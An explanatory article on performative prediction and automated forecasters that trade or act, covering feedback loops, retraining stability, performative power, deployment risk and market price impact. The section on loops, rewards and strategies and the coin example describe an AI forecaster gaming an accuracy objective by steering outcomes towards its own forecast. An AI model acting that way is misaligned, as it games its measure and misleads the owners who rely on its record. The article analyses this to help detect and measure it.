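# Forecasting systems that act on the systems they forecast

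## What it means for a forecaster to act

An acting forecaster is a system whose forecasts lead to actions, such as trades, loans or medical treatments, with little or no human approval of each one. Those actions can change the events the system is meant to predict. This can happen whenever someone uses a forecast of share prices, loan defaults or hospital admissions. It seldom happens with weather forecasts, because rain falls whether or not anyone predicted it.

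Suppose a model estimates, once a minute, what a company's shares will cost an hour later. Its owner posts the estimates on a website, and nobody trades on them. These forecasts are passive because they don't change the outcome, so the owner can measure their accuracy by comparing them with the prices that follow. The owner then gives the same model a trading account and a rule to buy 10,000 shares whenever the estimate exceeds the current price by more than ten cents. With the shares at $50.00, an estimate of $50.20 now triggers a purchase, which pushes the price up a little, so the estimate affects the price it was meant to predict. When an estimate comes true, the owner can no longer tell from the record whether the price would have risen anyway or the purchase helped to raise it.

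### The loop in five steps

Researchers in machine learning call this performative prediction, in which using a model changes the distribution of the data it predicts. *When Predictions Shape Reality* (Fybish and Susnjak, 2025), a review of 84 works on the subject, describes a cycle in which a deployed model influences its environment, the environment generates new data, and developers retrain the model on those data. For a system that trades, it helps to divide the cycle into more steps.

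1. **Data.** The system takes in prices, news, company accounts or whatever else it uses.
2. **Forecast.** The model turns the data into a number, such as a 60% chance that the price will rise within the hour.
3. **Decision rule.** A rule turns the number into an intended action: above 55%, buy 10,000 shares.
4. **Execution.** A program sends the orders, and chooses their size, timing and price.
5. **Changed data.** The trades alter prices, other traders react, and the results return to the system as new data.

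Each step can fail while the others work. A good forecast does harm if the decision rule stakes too much on it, and a sound decision does harm if the execution program sends the same order many times. The system's trades also feed back into the model at two speeds. The model receives new prices within a fraction of a second, so it can react to its own trades even without retraining. When it is retrained weeks or months later, the same trades become training examples.

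The data can change in more than one way, as in a lending example from Fybish and Susnjak's review. If a bank charges an applicant with a poor score a higher interest rate, default becomes more likely, which changes the outcome the next model learns from. If the bank refuses the loan, there is no repayment record, and the next model learns only from applicants the previous one favoured.

### Grades of authority

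How much a forecast can do by itself depends on what its owner has authorised. The lowest level of authorisation allows only publication. For example, in *July 2026 AI forecasts and rationales* (2026), Bright Line Watch, which monitors the state of US democracy, published probabilities from three companies' AI systems beside those of experts and an online forecasting community, and left readers to decide how to use them.

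Advising ties the forecast to a particular decision. In *The AI Superforecasters Are Here*, the blogger Scott Alexander (2026) describes asking a system from the company FutureSearch how likely it was that the rate of respiratory infections in the United States would halve by 2040, the hope behind a newly funded research project. The system answered 7% and cited 212 sources. A donor who used that figure to decide on a grant would be taking advice from a forecaster, but the donor would still make the decision and send the money.

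In the next grade, acting with approval, the system prepares the action and a person confirms it. The value of the confirmation depends on whether the person has the time and information to refuse. A person may well catch a mistake when approving one large purchase a day, but probably not when approving three hundred an hour, and a system supervised that way is effectively an acting forecaster. When a system acts alone within limits, no one confirms its actions. The owner limits the size of a position, the loss in a day or what the system may buy, and the system places orders within those limits directly.

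A higher grade does not always mean a larger effect. In 1954, the economists Emile Grunberg and Franco Modigliani distinguished private predictions, which have no causal power, from public ones, which can alter the course of events (Hardt and Mendler-Dünner, 2023, *Performative Prediction*). By that standard, a central bank's published inflation forecast is far more powerful than a hobbyist's trading program with $500 to spend. A trading firm complicates the distinction because it keeps its forecasts secret but still affects the market through the orders it places.

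Speed, scale and the number of similar systems therefore matter as much as the grade. Speed determines how many times the loop can run before a person notices something wrong. The effects of a lending model's decisions may take years to appear, while those of a trading program's may appear in less than a second. Scale matters relative to the size of the market. An order that has no noticeable effect on a large company's share price could double a small company's.

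The number of systems matters because many small actions in the same direction add up to a large one, and AI makes it cheap to run many forecasters. Alexander's answer took five minutes and cost $8, while a team of expert human forecasters might have taken weeks and charged tens of thousands of dollars. A rival company's system gave 8.8% on the same question, close to FutureSearch's 7%. Such agreement is reassuring to someone seeking advice, but if both systems had been trading, they would have placed two sets of orders on the same side.

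### How orders reach a market

Most of the detailed evidence on automated systems that act comes from financial markets, so this section uses some trading terms. Share and futures exchanges mostly match buyers with sellers through an order book, a running list of offers to buy and sell at stated prices. A limit order sets the worst price the trader will accept, and it stays in the book if nobody will trade at that price. A market order has no price limit and trades immediately against orders already in the book.

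Suppose that sellers are offering 300 shares at $50.01, 400 at $50.02 and 500 at $50.05. A market order for 1,000 shares takes all of the first two lots and 300 shares of the last. The buyer pays just under $50.03 per share on average, and the cheapest remaining share costs $50.05, four cents more than before. That increase is the order's price impact. If 5,000 shares had been on offer at $50.01, the same order would not have changed the best price. Market depth is the volume of waiting orders. It provides liquidity, which is the ease of trading without moving the price.

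Much of the depth comes from market makers, firms that offer to buy and sell at the same time and earn the gap between the two prices, which is two cents in the example. They lose money if the price moves against them while they hold shares they never wanted to keep. When prices swing, many of them widen the gap, offer smaller amounts or withdraw, so the depth a trader saw when the market was calm may disappear. Many market makers today are high-frequency traders, which trade very often and very fast and hold small positions for short periods.

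A pension fund that wants to sell a million shares uses an execution algorithm, a program that splits a large order into small ones and decides when to send them. A single market order would use up the buy orders at the best prices and sell the remaining shares for less. The fund might instead use futures, which are contracts to buy or sell something at an agreed price on a later date. Futures on a share index let a trader bet on, or insure against, a move in the whole market with a single kind of contract. Other firms trade on any gap between the prices of the futures and the underlying shares, so a disturbance in one soon reaches the other.

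Official post-mortems of trading incidents are among the best records of automated systems going wrong, but many concern execution algorithms that forecast nothing, or only the next few minutes' trading volume. The program that sold index futures during the Flash Crash of May 2010, when US share prices plunged and recovered within minutes, followed instructions about how fast to sell and did not forecast prices. Such incidents are good evidence about the later steps of the loop, from decision to execution to changed data. They provide little evidence about whether a forecasting model will go wrong once it trains on the results of its own trades, and none about whether it will learn to use its influence.

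### Loops, rewards and strategies

Discussions of acting forecasters often conflate a feedback loop with no goal, an objective that rewards influence, and a learned strategy that exploits that objective. Each calls for different evidence and different remedies.

The bank's lending model is part of a feedback loop that has no goal. Its developers fit it to past repayments, and no one rewarded it for causing defaults. But when it predicts a high risk of default, the bank charges a high interest rate, which causes some of the defaults it predicted. Such loops can also make a forecast wrong. In an example from Hardt and Mendler-Dünner, a traffic service predicts that a road will be empty, so drivers switch to it and fill it. Better measurement, or a model that accounts for the reaction, may be enough to deal with such cases.

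An objective rewards influence when a system can improve its score by changing the outcome, whether or not any system ever learns to do so. Hardt and Mendler-Dünner make this precise by splitting a model's error after deployment into two parts: the error it would have on the data as they stand, and the change in error caused by deployment shifting the data. Learning reduces the first part by finding a better fit, while steering reduces the second by moving the outcome. If the owner of the share-price model grades it on how close its estimates come to the actual price, and lets it buy shares, then buying until the price reaches $50.20 earns as good a grade as correctly predicting that it would.

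A system graded on accuracy gains when its own purchase moves the price towards its forecast, but a system graded on profit usually loses by the same movement, because the shares it still has to buy become more expensive. It profits from its influence only in particular circumstances, for instance when it already holds something whose value depends on the price it can move.

A learned strategy goes further, because training has shaped the system to earn the reward for influence. This is agent-like behaviour, where design or training selects outputs for their effect on the outcome. Neither an objective that permits steering nor a forecast that came true after a large trade establishes that a system steers. More convincing evidence would come from training two copies of a system, one whose orders move prices and one whose orders do not, and finding that only the first learned to place orders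 that profit from their own effect on the price.

### AI forecasters in 2026

These distinctions began to matter more in 2026, when AI forecasts became good enough to act on. The forecasting website Metaculus regularly compares a team of ten professional forecasters with a team of the ten best AI systems, or bots, in its tournament. In the second quarter of 2025, the bots trailed by 20.03 points per question. *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results* (Wilson, 2026) reports that the gap was 1.25 points in spring 2026 and 0.26 in the summer. Two equally good teams would produce a gap at least as large as the summer one about 93% of the time (p = 0.935). Professionals still took the top four places when Wilson ranked people and bots individually, so the best people kept some advantage. Only the best bots nearly matched the professionals as a team, since a team of all 274 bots finished 12.08 points behind.

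In August, bots held five of the top ten places in the Metaculus Cup, a contest open to people and machines, according to *Tetlock Among the Machines* (de Neufville, 2026). A year earlier, de Neufville, who works with one of the companies involved, had written that language models could not compete with the best human forecasters. In September, AI systems took the top two places. It was the first time an AI had won the cup, according to *Start-ups are betting on AI to predict the future* (AFP, October 2026).

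ForecastBench, a separate test, compares AI systems with superforecasters, people with exceptional records in forecasting tournaments. In July the Forecasting Research Institute reported in *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench* that systems from Cassi AI, xAI and Google DeepMind were statistically indistinguishable from superforecasters. However, the human forecasts date from 2024, and the statistical adjustment used to compare them with answers to newer questions grows less reliable with time. Harford (2026), in *AI can forecast the future. Should we let it?*, gives the scores as 68.9 for the typical superforecaster, 68.8 for the best specialised AI and 62.8 for ordinary people. On this scale a perfect forecaster scores 100, and one who answers 50% to everything scores 50.

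Some owners already trade on such forecasts. One founder told Alexander that an AI system had turned $35 into $2 million in seven months on Kalshi, an exchange where people bet on events, and another claimed to be beating the stock market by 25%. Both accounts are the founders' own, and successful traders are more likely to tell their stories than unsuccessful ones. Harford reports that AI systems do no better or worse than the market on at least one much-studied question, interest rate decisions.

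The contests also don't test conditional forecasting, which a system needs in order to act. A system about to buy 10,000 shares must predict what the price will be if it buys them, whereas the answer to a tournament question doesn't depend on what the bot predicts. In *The AI Forecasting Agenda* (2026), Alexander reports that when the Forecasting Research Institute tested conditional questions about a year earlier, AI systems did significantly worse on them than on ordinary ones. Experts whom Alexander consulted in November still placed AI systems below top superforecasters.

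Even a correct conditional forecast can mislead readers about cause and effect. In Alexander's example, the opposition may be more likely to win an election if the economy is already failing, so a forecast of a bad economy given an opposition victory is little evidence of what the victory would cause. Similarly, a trading system buys when it expects a price to rise, so its records will show rises after purchases even if the purchases had no effect. To test whether AI systems can distinguish an action's effects from what merely tends to accompany it, researchers at the institute are using *Freeciv*, a strategy game in which they can reload a saved position, change one thing and play on. Nobody can rerun a trading day with one order left out, so estimates of how an order affected the price have to come from indirect comparisons.

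## How a forecast changes its own target

A forecast that people act on can help cause or prevent the event it describes. If a respected analyst predicts that a bank will run out of cash, depositors may withdraw their savings and empty it, which makes the forecast self-fulfilling. If a water agency predicts a shortage, the city may avoid one by banning garden watering, which makes the forecast self-defeating. Both effects distort the forecaster's record, since the analyst's forecast counts as correct even if the bank was sound beforehand, and the agency's counts as wrong even if it judged the reservoir perfectly.

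According to Hardt and Mendler-Dünner, the economist Oskar Morgenstern argued in 1928 that accurate economic forecasting was impossible because any forecast with enough authority would change the activity it described. In *The Predictability of Social Events* (1954), Grunberg and Modigliani asked whether a forecast that everyone hears and reacts to can still come true. They studied prices, and Herbert Simon asked the same question about elections that year. All three concluded that such a forecast can come true, provided the outcome responds smoothly to it.

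### Allowing for the reaction

In Simon's example, voters react to polls. Some may join the side that is ahead (a bandwagon effect), and others the side that is behind (an underdog effect). Suppose the underdog effect dominates, and a candidate's share of the vote will be 66% minus a fifth of the share the pollster announces. If the pollster announces 60%, the candidate gets 54%. If the pollster corrects the figure to 54%, the candidate gets 55.2%. But if the pollster announces 55%, the candidate gets 55%.

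Let p be the published forecast and R(p) the outcome that follows it, both between 0 and 1. The forecast comes true if R(p) = p. When p is 0, the difference R(p) − p can't be negative, because no outcome lies below 0. When p is 1, it can't be positive, because no outcome lies above 1. If R is continuous, meaning that the outcome never jumps when the forecast changes slightly, the difference must be zero for some p from 0 to 1, and that forecast comes true. For forecasts of several quantities at once, the same conclusion follows from Brouwer's fixed-point theorem.

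This proves that a correct forecast exists without showing how to find it. To find it, the forecaster has to know R, and may get even its direction wrong. In a survey experiment, *How are Voters Influenced by Opinion Polls?*, voters who learned that a party was gaining became more likely to vote for it, and the researchers found no underdog effect. When reactions reinforce a forecast, several forecasts might come true. A bank might survive if the analyst puts its chance of failure at 2% and collapse if the analyst says 95%, and the argument gives no reason to prefer either number.

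Jordan (1980), in *On the predictability of economic events*, modeled a whole economy under uncertainty and found that a statistically correct public prediction may not exist unless the forecaster uses only a very narrow class of data. This is true even if the economy is otherwise well behaved. Grunberg (1986), in *Predictability and Reflexivity*, still maintained that in most self-defeating cases at least one correct prediction exists in principle.

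The continuity condition fails when someone acts on a cutoff. Suppose the city bans garden watering whenever the agency's forecast exceeds 50%, and the chance of a shortage is 10% with the ban and 70% without it. A forecast of 70% triggers the ban, which lowers the chance to 10%. A forecast of 10% doesn't trigger it, so the chance stays at 70%. No forecast can match the chance that results from it. Automated systems often use such cutoffs. For example, a rule that buys shares when the forecast is above 55% and does nothing below that turns a tiny change in the forecast into a large change in behaviour.

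### Models that retrain on their own effects

Perdomo, Zrnic and colleagues (2020) brought the question into machine learning, where a model makes many predictions and developers retrain it as new data arrive. They describe the reaction with a distribution map, D(θ), which gives the distribution of data that results from using the model with parameters θ (the numbers that training adjusts). If the forecasts are passive, D(θ) is the same for every θ.

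A model's risk is its average error on a given distribution, according to a measure of error, or loss, that the developers choose. Its performative risk is its risk on the data that its own use produces:

PR(θ) = Risk(θ, D(θ))

Changing a model's parameters changes both its predictions and the data, so a model can be best in two ways. A stable point is a model with the lowest risk on the data it produces, so retraining on those data returns the same model. An optimal point is a model with the lowest performative risk, which is calculated for each model on the data that model would produce.

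*Dissecting Performative Prediction* (Kehrenberg, Sanguino Bautiste and colleagues, 2026) explains that a model's stability is much easier to check than its optimality. To check stability, developers can collect data while the current model is deployed, retrain it on that data and see whether it changes. To show that the model is optimal, they would have to know how every alternative model would perform once deployed.

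Perdomo and colleagues proved that repeated retraining converges to a unique stable point when

ε < γ/β

The sensitivity ε limits how far the data can move when the parameters change by one unit. The smoothness β limits how quickly the slope of the loss can change as the data or the parameters change. The curvature γ measures how sharply the loss rises as the parameters move away from their best values. Each round of retraining multiplies the distance to the stable point by at most εβ/γ, so the distance shrinks towards zero if that ratio is below 1. In some constructed examples, retraining never settles because the loss isn't curved enough, the loss isn't smooth enough, or the data react too strongly.

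### A linear example

Suppose the average outcome is 10 + e × forecast, where e is the strength of the feedback, and the developers measure squared error. The best forecast for any batch of data is the batch's average. In this case β and γ are equal, so the condition for convergence is that e lies between −1 and 1. The stable point is the forecast that equals the average outcome it produces, which is 10/(1 − e).

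Starting from a forecast of zero, and with enough data in each round for the noise to average out, retraining gives these forecasts:

| Round | e = 0.5, latest data only | e = −1.5, latest data only | e = −1.5, all data so far |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 1 | 10 | 10 | 10 |
| 2 | 15 | −5 | 2.5 |
| 3 | 17.5 | 17.5 | 3.75 |
| 4 | 18.75 | −16.25 | 3.91 |
| Stable point | 20 | 4 | 4 |

With e = 0.5, each round halves the forecast's distance from 20. With e = −1.5, there is a stable point at 4, but retraining on the latest data overshoots it by more each time. The distance from 4 grows from 6 to 9 to 13.5 as the forecast swings from one side to the other. Retraining more often in response to these errors would only make the swings come faster.

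The last column shows that the forecast settles near 4 if the developers retrain on all the data collected so far, because each new round counts for less and the corrections become smaller. Farina and Perdomo (2026), in *The Stability of Online Algorithms in Performative Prediction*, proved a much more general result. It applies to any learning method whose average regret tends to zero, where regret is the extra loss compared with the best single model in hindsight. If developers keep all the models such a method produces and choose one at random for each use, the mixture becomes stable, however the data react. Finding a single stable model can be computationally intractable once the feedback passes the 2020 threshold, and such a model may not exist if the data react abruptly. In the water example, retraining on the latest data would make the forecast alternate between 10% and 70% forever.

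Strong positive feedback is harder to control in the linear example. With e = 1.5 the stable point is −20, and retraining from zero moves the forecast away from it, to 10, 25 and 47.5. Smaller corrections slow this movement but do not stop it. Mendler-Dünner, Perdomo and colleagues (2020), in *Stochastic Optimization for Performative Prediction*, proved for a similar linear case that when feedback exceeds the threshold, gradient descent, a training method that improves a model in small steps, diverges at every step size. At e = 1 there is no stable point, because the outcome always exceeds the forecast by 10.

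### Learning and steering

In the linear example, the stable point is also optimal because the feedback changes the average outcome but not the spread of outcomes around it. The stable and optimal points differ when a forecast can make the outcome easier to predict. Perdomo and colleagues illustrate this with a coin whose bias depends on the forecast. In a simple version, the coin lands heads 60% of the time after a forecast of 50%, and each additional percentage point in the forecast raises the chance of heads by 0.3 points.

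The stable forecast is about 64.3%, which matches the chance of heads it produces. Its average squared error is 0.230, all of it due to the coin's randomness. A forecast of 75% raises the chance of heads only to 67.5%, so it is wrong by 7.5 points. Yet its average squared error is 0.225, the lowest possible, because a more lopsided coin is easier to predict, which reduces the error by more than the exaggeration adds.

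In the same example, learning and steering can favour different forecasts. The 75% forecast has an error of 0.241 on data from the coin that lands heads 64.3% of the time. That is worse than the current forecast, so the 75% forecast would fail a test on past data. Once deployed, it steers the coin, which reduces its error by 0.016, to 0.225.

*Performative Power* (Hardt, Jagadeesan and Mendler-Dünner, 2022) distinguishes two ways of choosing a model. Ex-ante optimisation fits the model to existing data, while ex-post optimisation chooses a model for its results after deployment, either by running live experiments or by explicitly modelling the reaction to it. The developers of the coin forecaster would never arrive at 75% by fitting old data, but they could easily do so by trying several forecasts on real users and keeping the one with the lowest error, even if no developer intended to influence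 the coin.

A stable model is sometimes close to optimal. Perdomo and colleagues proved that the distance between a stable model and an optimal one is at most 2Lε/γ, where L limits how steeply the loss changes with the data, ε limits how much the data react to the model, and γ is the loss's minimum curvature. If the data react little and the loss is well curved, developers who retrain until the model stops changing end up close to the optimal model, even if they ignore its ability to steer the data.

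*Outside the Echo Chamber* (Miller, Perdomo and Zrnic, 2021) showed that a stable point can be the worst model available, even when retraining converges to it. For example, a hypothetical bus company runs θ buses an hour at a total cost of θ²/2, and each bus earns 0.75θ because frequent services attract passengers. The company assumes that each bus will keep earning its latest amount, r, in which case running r buses would be most profitable. With 8 buses, each earns 6, so the company cuts the number to 6. Each then earns 4.5, so it cuts the number to 4.5. Profit falls from 16 to 9 to about 5, and the company approaches a stable point with no buses and no profit, even though it bases every cut on accurate data about current passengers. The feedback of 0.75 satisfies the convergence condition, so retraining reliably leads to the worst result.

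### Performative power

How much a forecaster can gain by steering depends on how far it can move the people or prices it predicts. Hardt and colleagues call this its performative power. They define it as the largest average change in participants' data that any action open to the firm could cause:

P = max over actions f of the average of dist(z(u), z_f(u))

Here z(u) is the data of participant u under current conditions, z_f(u) is what that data would be if the firm took action f, and dist is a chosen measure of the difference between them. The average covers all participants and any randomness in how they respond. For a video platform, the data might be the hours each person spends watching a certain type of video. The definition doesn't require an investigator to know the firm's aims or the boundaries of its market, which are often hard to determine for digital platforms.

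The researchers proved that a firm's gain from steering, compared with training on past data, is at most a constant times its performative power, P, so a firm with no performative power can't do better by steering. In their theoretical model, a monopoly has the most power, and being able to tailor decisions to individuals adds to it. When two firms offer services that are perfect substitutes, each firm's power can fall to zero because customers can leave.

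Investigators can estimate a lower limit for P by measuring the effect of a single action. Hardt and Mendler-Dünner describe an online experiment on search rankings in which consistently moving a result down from first place changed its traffic by as much as 66%. They then consider a hypothetical price-comparison site that gets 80% of its visitors from Google, with 70% of those visitors arriving while the site ranks in the top two places. Assuming a somewhat smaller effect in second place, they multiply 0.8 × 0.7 × 0.8 × 0.66 and conclude that Google could influence about 30% of the site's traffic.

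For a trading fund, performative power would be the largest average change in a price that its orders could cause. The reassuring result about competition doesn't easily apply to funds, because customers can leave a platform that treats them badly, whereas a market price combines everyone's orders, including those of many small funds acting on the same forecast.

### Accurate forecasts of any event

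Grunberg, Modigliani and Simon assumed that the outcome responds continuously to the forecast, and they left open how to find a forecast that comes true. *Revisiting the Predictability of Performative, Social Events* (Perdomo, 2025) drops that assumption and gives an efficient procedure that can always produce accurate forecasts of a social event, however the event responds to them, if the forecaster may choose between forecasts at random.

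Accuracy here means multicalibration. When a calibrated forecaster gives an event a 30% chance, the event happens 30% of the time. Multicalibration also requires this within each of many groups, such as young people or the residents of one district. Formally, each test c in a collection assigns a weight to every combination of circumstances x and forecast p. For every test, the average of c(x, p) × (y − p) must be close to zero, where y is the outcome.

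One suitable algorithm keeps a tally of its past errors. In a new case, for each possible forecast, it adds up those errors, giving more weight to those from similar cases with similar forecasts. It chooses a forecast for which the weighted errors cancel out. If the sum shows that even 100% would have been too low in similar cases, it chooses 100%, and if even 0% would have been too high, it chooses 0%. After many rounds, the final forecaster uses the forecasting rule from a randomly chosen earlier round. Its calibration error shrinks roughly in proportion to one over the square root of the number of rounds, so halving the error takes about four times as much data.

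In the water example, the agency can deal with the cutoff by randomising its forecasts. It forecasts just under 50% in two thirds of years, chosen at random, and just over 50% in the rest. The higher forecast leads the city to ban garden watering, so the bans are in effect random too. The chance of a shortage is 70% without a ban and 10% with one, so shortages occur in half of all years and the forecasts of about 50% are correct on average. But shortages follow 70% of the 49.9% forecasts and only 10% of the 50.1% forecasts. The algorithm still passes its tests because they vary smoothly with the forecast, and so treat 49.9% and 50.1% as practically the same number.

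Calibrated forecasts may also be useless. Perdomo constructs an event whose probability is always one percentage point closer to 50% than the forecast, except that a forecast of exactly 50% makes it 51%. A forecaster that mixes 50% with a number slightly above it is stable and passes every smooth calibration test. But it explains none of the variation in outcomes, and its squared error of about 0.25 is about as large as any forecast's would be. A forecast of 0% would make the event happen only 1% of the time, with an error of 0.01. That forecast is optimal but not stable, because retraining would raise it to 1%, then 2%, and so on towards 50%. To keep forecasting 0%, a forecaster would have to influence the outcome deliberately.

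Perdomo's result applies when outcomes stay within a fixed range and forecasts affect only the outcome. But forecasts can also change the information that goes into a model. In an example from Kehrenberg and colleagues, families buy more books after learning that a model uses the number of books at home to predict a student's success. Farina and Perdomo's mixtures cover such cases, as well as cases with several forecasters or with reactions that depend on earlier models. The mixtures are guaranteed to be stable, but a stable mixture can still perform badly.

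### Historical risk and deployment risk

All these methods learn from data collected while the forecaster is in use, but a firm deciding whether to connect a new forecaster to a trading account usually has only data from before the forecaster acted. In *Algometrics*, Schmitt (2026) examines what can be learned from such data. Historical risk is a forecaster's expected error on data it did not influence. Deployment risk is its expected error once its forecasts drive actions, at a given level of adoption, which can be measured by the share of capital that follows the forecasts. Schmitt calls the difference between the two risks the feedback gap.

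In Schmitt's simplest model, the next outcome is

Y = μ(H) + βA + noise

where H is the history available to the forecaster, μ(H) is the part of the outcome that the history predicts, A is the action and β is the feedback coefficient. In passive data A is always zero, so βA is zero too, whatever the value of β. Suppose a forecaster predicts μ(H) perfectly and trades an amount equal to its forecast. If the forecasts average zero with a variance of 1, and the noise has a variance of 0.25, its historical risk is 0.25. Its deployment risk is β² + 0.25, which is still 0.25 if β is zero, but 0.50 if β is 0.5 and 1.25 if β is −1. All three cases produce identical histories. A longer record or a cleverer statistical method can't tell them apart, because the record contains no information about β.

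A firm that already trades has a record of its actions, but that record alone may not show whether its purchases raised the price. Mendler-Dünner, Ding and Wang (2022), in *Anticipating Performativity by Predicting from Predictions*, studied models that always make the same prediction from the same inputs. If a firm trades on such a model, its record can't separate the effect of the predictions on the price from the effect of the inputs.

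The same researchers calculated how much error old data can cause when a firm replaces its model. If predictions affect outcomes linearly, a forecaster trained on data from the old model's time has an extra squared error equal to the square of the effect's strength times the average squared difference between the two models' predictions. With a strength of 0.5 and predictions that differ by 2, the extra error is 1. A minor update therefore adds little error, but a very different model can make the old data worthless.

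Passive testing is adequate when a forecaster has little influence. Schmitt proves that the feedback gap can't exceed a limit that depends on how steeply the loss changes with the outcome, how strongly the outcome responds to actions, and how large those actions are. The limit doesn't depend on the model's complexity, so a one-line rule that controls billions of dollars can have a far larger gap than an elaborate neural network that trades $500.

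### When the better forecaster becomes the worse one

Feedback can also reverse the ranking of two forecasters. In Schmitt's example, a signal H has an average of zero and a variance of 1, and without any trading the outcome is H plus noise with a variance of 0.25. One forecaster predicts the full signal, H, and a conservative one predicts 0.25H. Write cH for the forecast, so that c is 1 or 0.25. When traders act on it, their orders push the outcome against the signal:

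Y = H − 1.35αcH + noise

Here α is the level of adoption, from 0 when nobody acts on the forecast to 1 at full adoption. The expected squared error is (c(1 + 1.35α) − 1)² + 0.25, which gives the following values:

| Adoption (α) | Error when predicting H | Error when predicting 0.25H |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.25 | 0.81 |
| 0.2 | 0.32 | 0.72 |
| 0.444 | 0.61 | 0.61 |
| 0.7 | 1.14 | 0.51 |
| 1 | 2.07 | 0.42 |

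The full-signal forecaster is clearly better on historical data, but at full adoption its error is almost five times the conservative forecaster's. When the signal is 2, the full-signal forecaster predicts 2, but the resulting trades move the average outcome to −0.7, so even the predicted direction is wrong. For the same signal, the conservative forecaster predicts 0.5 and the average outcome is 1.325. The conservative forecaster's error falls as adoption rises because the resulting trades move the outcome closer to its forecast.

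Each forecaster's error is measured against outcomes its own trades produce, so the comparison is between two policies as well as two sets of predictions. Neither forecaster accounts for the feedback, so the result doesn't support caution in general. A forecaster that knew the feedback coefficient would predict about 0.43H at full adoption, and its only error would be the noise. That forecast is the stable point of the example, but retraining on the latest data reaches it only when 1.35α is below 1, or adoption is below about 0.74. At full adoption, retraining from c = 0 would give c values of 1, −0.35 and 1.47, with the swings growing each time.

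Schmitt's figures illustrate a mechanism and do not describe any real asset. Schmitt links the mechanism to research that found that published trading signals lose predictive power once they become widely known, and to August 2007, when many funds with similar strategies lost money at the same time. Schmitt recommends that developers publish a crowding curve, which shows a forecaster's performance at several levels of adoption. Ordinary benchmarks report performance only at the first adoption level in the table.

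### Randomised actions as measurement

To measure feedback, a firm needs actions that vary for reasons unrelated to the signal. The most direct method is to randomise them. Suppose a fund tosses a coin each time its forecaster recommends a standard-size purchase, and buys only on heads. The signals are then equally strong on average in the heads and tails groups, so the difference in later prices measures the effect of buying. Schmitt proves that in a linear model, ordinary regression on such data recovers the feedback coefficient, with an error that shrinks in inverse proportion to the square root of the number of observations. The firm can then estimate the deployment risk of other trading rules it might use.

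If buying moves the price by a hundredth of the standard deviation of its usual fluctuations, the experiment needs about 160,000 independent coin tosses to get a standard error half as large as the effect. The fund also gives up half its recommended purchases. Varying the size of each order slightly would cost the fund less, but variations a tenth as large need a hundred times as many observations for the same precision.

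Other sources of variation can replace the coin. A firm might introduce the forecaster at different times in different markets, or find orders that somebody placed for unrelated reasons. Mendler-Dünner, Ding and Wang found that predictions with only a few possible values can also help, because their effects change in steps while the effects of the inputs change gradually. Cutoffs can help in the same way. If a system buys only when its estimate is above 55%, estimates of 54.9% and 55.1% rest on almost the same information but lead to different actions. So although a cutoff can prevent a stable point from existing, it also makes the feedback easier to measure. These methods depend on a record of what the model predicted at the time, which many organisations don't keep.

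Schmitt's model describes one step and assumes that the effect of an order is proportional to its size. In real markets, doubling an order usually less than doubles its price impact, so a straight line fitted to small orders can overstate the impact of large ones. The model also starts each forecast from a history unaffected by earlier orders. In practice, today's orders become part of the history that the forecaster uses tomorrow, and other traders may learn to anticipate such orders.

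A small trial may also be misleading about general use. Rodemann, Fischer-Abaigar and colleagues (2026), in *Performative Learning Theory*, analyse predictions that affect both the people in a sample and the wider population. In the worst case, the predictions bring about the predicted outcomes in the sample but prevent them in the population, so the trial looks successful even though the forecaster will fail in general use. They also find a trade-off between changing the world and learning from it. A trading fund can randomise its own orders to learn how they affect the price. The most serious gap is that this doesn't show how many other funds will adopt the same signal or what the price will do when they all trade on it.

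## How trading on a forecast moves the price

In a financial market, a forecast moves the price through the orders it triggers. These orders move the price partly by using up waiting orders, as in the earlier example of a purchase of 1,000 shares. They may also reveal information. When somebody buys heavily, market makers suspect that the buyer knows something they don't and raise their prices, even if plenty of shares are still on offer.

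When a purchase raises the price only by using up sell orders, the rise soon fades as new sellers replace them. A rise that reflects real information should persist.

### Kyle's model

*Continuous Auctions and Insider Trading* (Kyle, 1985) derives how far market makers should move the price when they can't tell informed orders from uninformed ones. In the simplest version, a share has an uncertain final value v, with an average of p₀. An insider knows v and buys x shares. Noise traders, who trade for reasons unrelated to the share's value, buy a random amount u that averages zero. Market makers see only the total, x + u. Competition forces them to set the price at the share's expected value given that total.

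Suppose they use a linear rule:

price = p₀ + λ(x + u)

The coefficient λ is the price impact of one share. The insider expects a profit of (v − p₀ − λx)x, which is largest when x = (v − p₀)/2λ. The insider therefore buys half as many shares as it would take to push the expected price all the way to v. Market makers know this, and estimate v from the total by regression. Only one positive value of λ is consistent with both the insider's choice and the market makers' estimate:

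λ = (standard deviation of v) / (2 × standard deviation of u)

For example, suppose the share's value has a mean of $50 and a standard deviation of $2, and noise trading has a standard deviation of 100,000 shares. Then λ is $1 per 100,000 shares. An insider who knows the share is worth $52 buys 100,000 shares, which raises the expected price to $51, and earns $100,000 on average. If noise trading doubles, λ halves, so the insider can buy twice as many shares with the same effect on the price.

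A forecaster that estimates the value at $52 could take the insider's place. It should buy 100,000 shares if its owner rewards profit, and 200,000 if its owner rewards accuracy. Buying 200,000 brings the expected price to $52, which matches the forecast but leaves no expected profit. Even a wrong forecast can move the price, because market makers see only the orders. A fund that bought 100,000 shares on a worthless forecast would raise the price by the same dollar, and would lose money once the true value became known.

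Kyle also studied a version with many rounds of trading. In that version, the insider spreads the purchases across rounds to hide them among the noise traders' orders, and the price reaches v only at the end.

### The square-root rule

In Kyle's model, an order twice as large has twice the impact. Measurements of large orders usually show a smaller increase:

impact = Y × σ × √(Q/V)

An order moves the price by about Yσ√(Q/V), where Q is the size of the order, V is the market's daily volume, σ is the daily volatility (the standard deviation of daily price changes) and Y is a constant of around 1. *Large Bets and Stock Market Crashes* (Kyle and Obizhaeva, 2023) gives a worked case with Y equal to 1. An order for 25% of daily volume, in a share with 2% daily volatility, moves the price by 2% × √0.25, or 1%. An order for 1% of daily volume moves it by 0.2%, so an order 25 times larger has five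 times the impact.

The best evidence that a trade moves the price in proportion to the square root of its size comes from the Tokyo Stock Exchange. In *Does the square-root price impact law belong to the strict universal scalings?*, Sato and Kanazawa (2024) analysed every trading account and every liquid stock on the exchange from 2012 to 2019. They treated successive market orders in the same direction from one trader as pieces of a single large order, and measured how the price changed over each series. They then estimated the exponent relating price change to order size, which is 0.5 for a square root and 1 for a straight line. The 2,299 estimates averaged 0.489. Simulated data that followed the square-root rule exactly also gave 0.489, so the small shortfall probably comes from the method.

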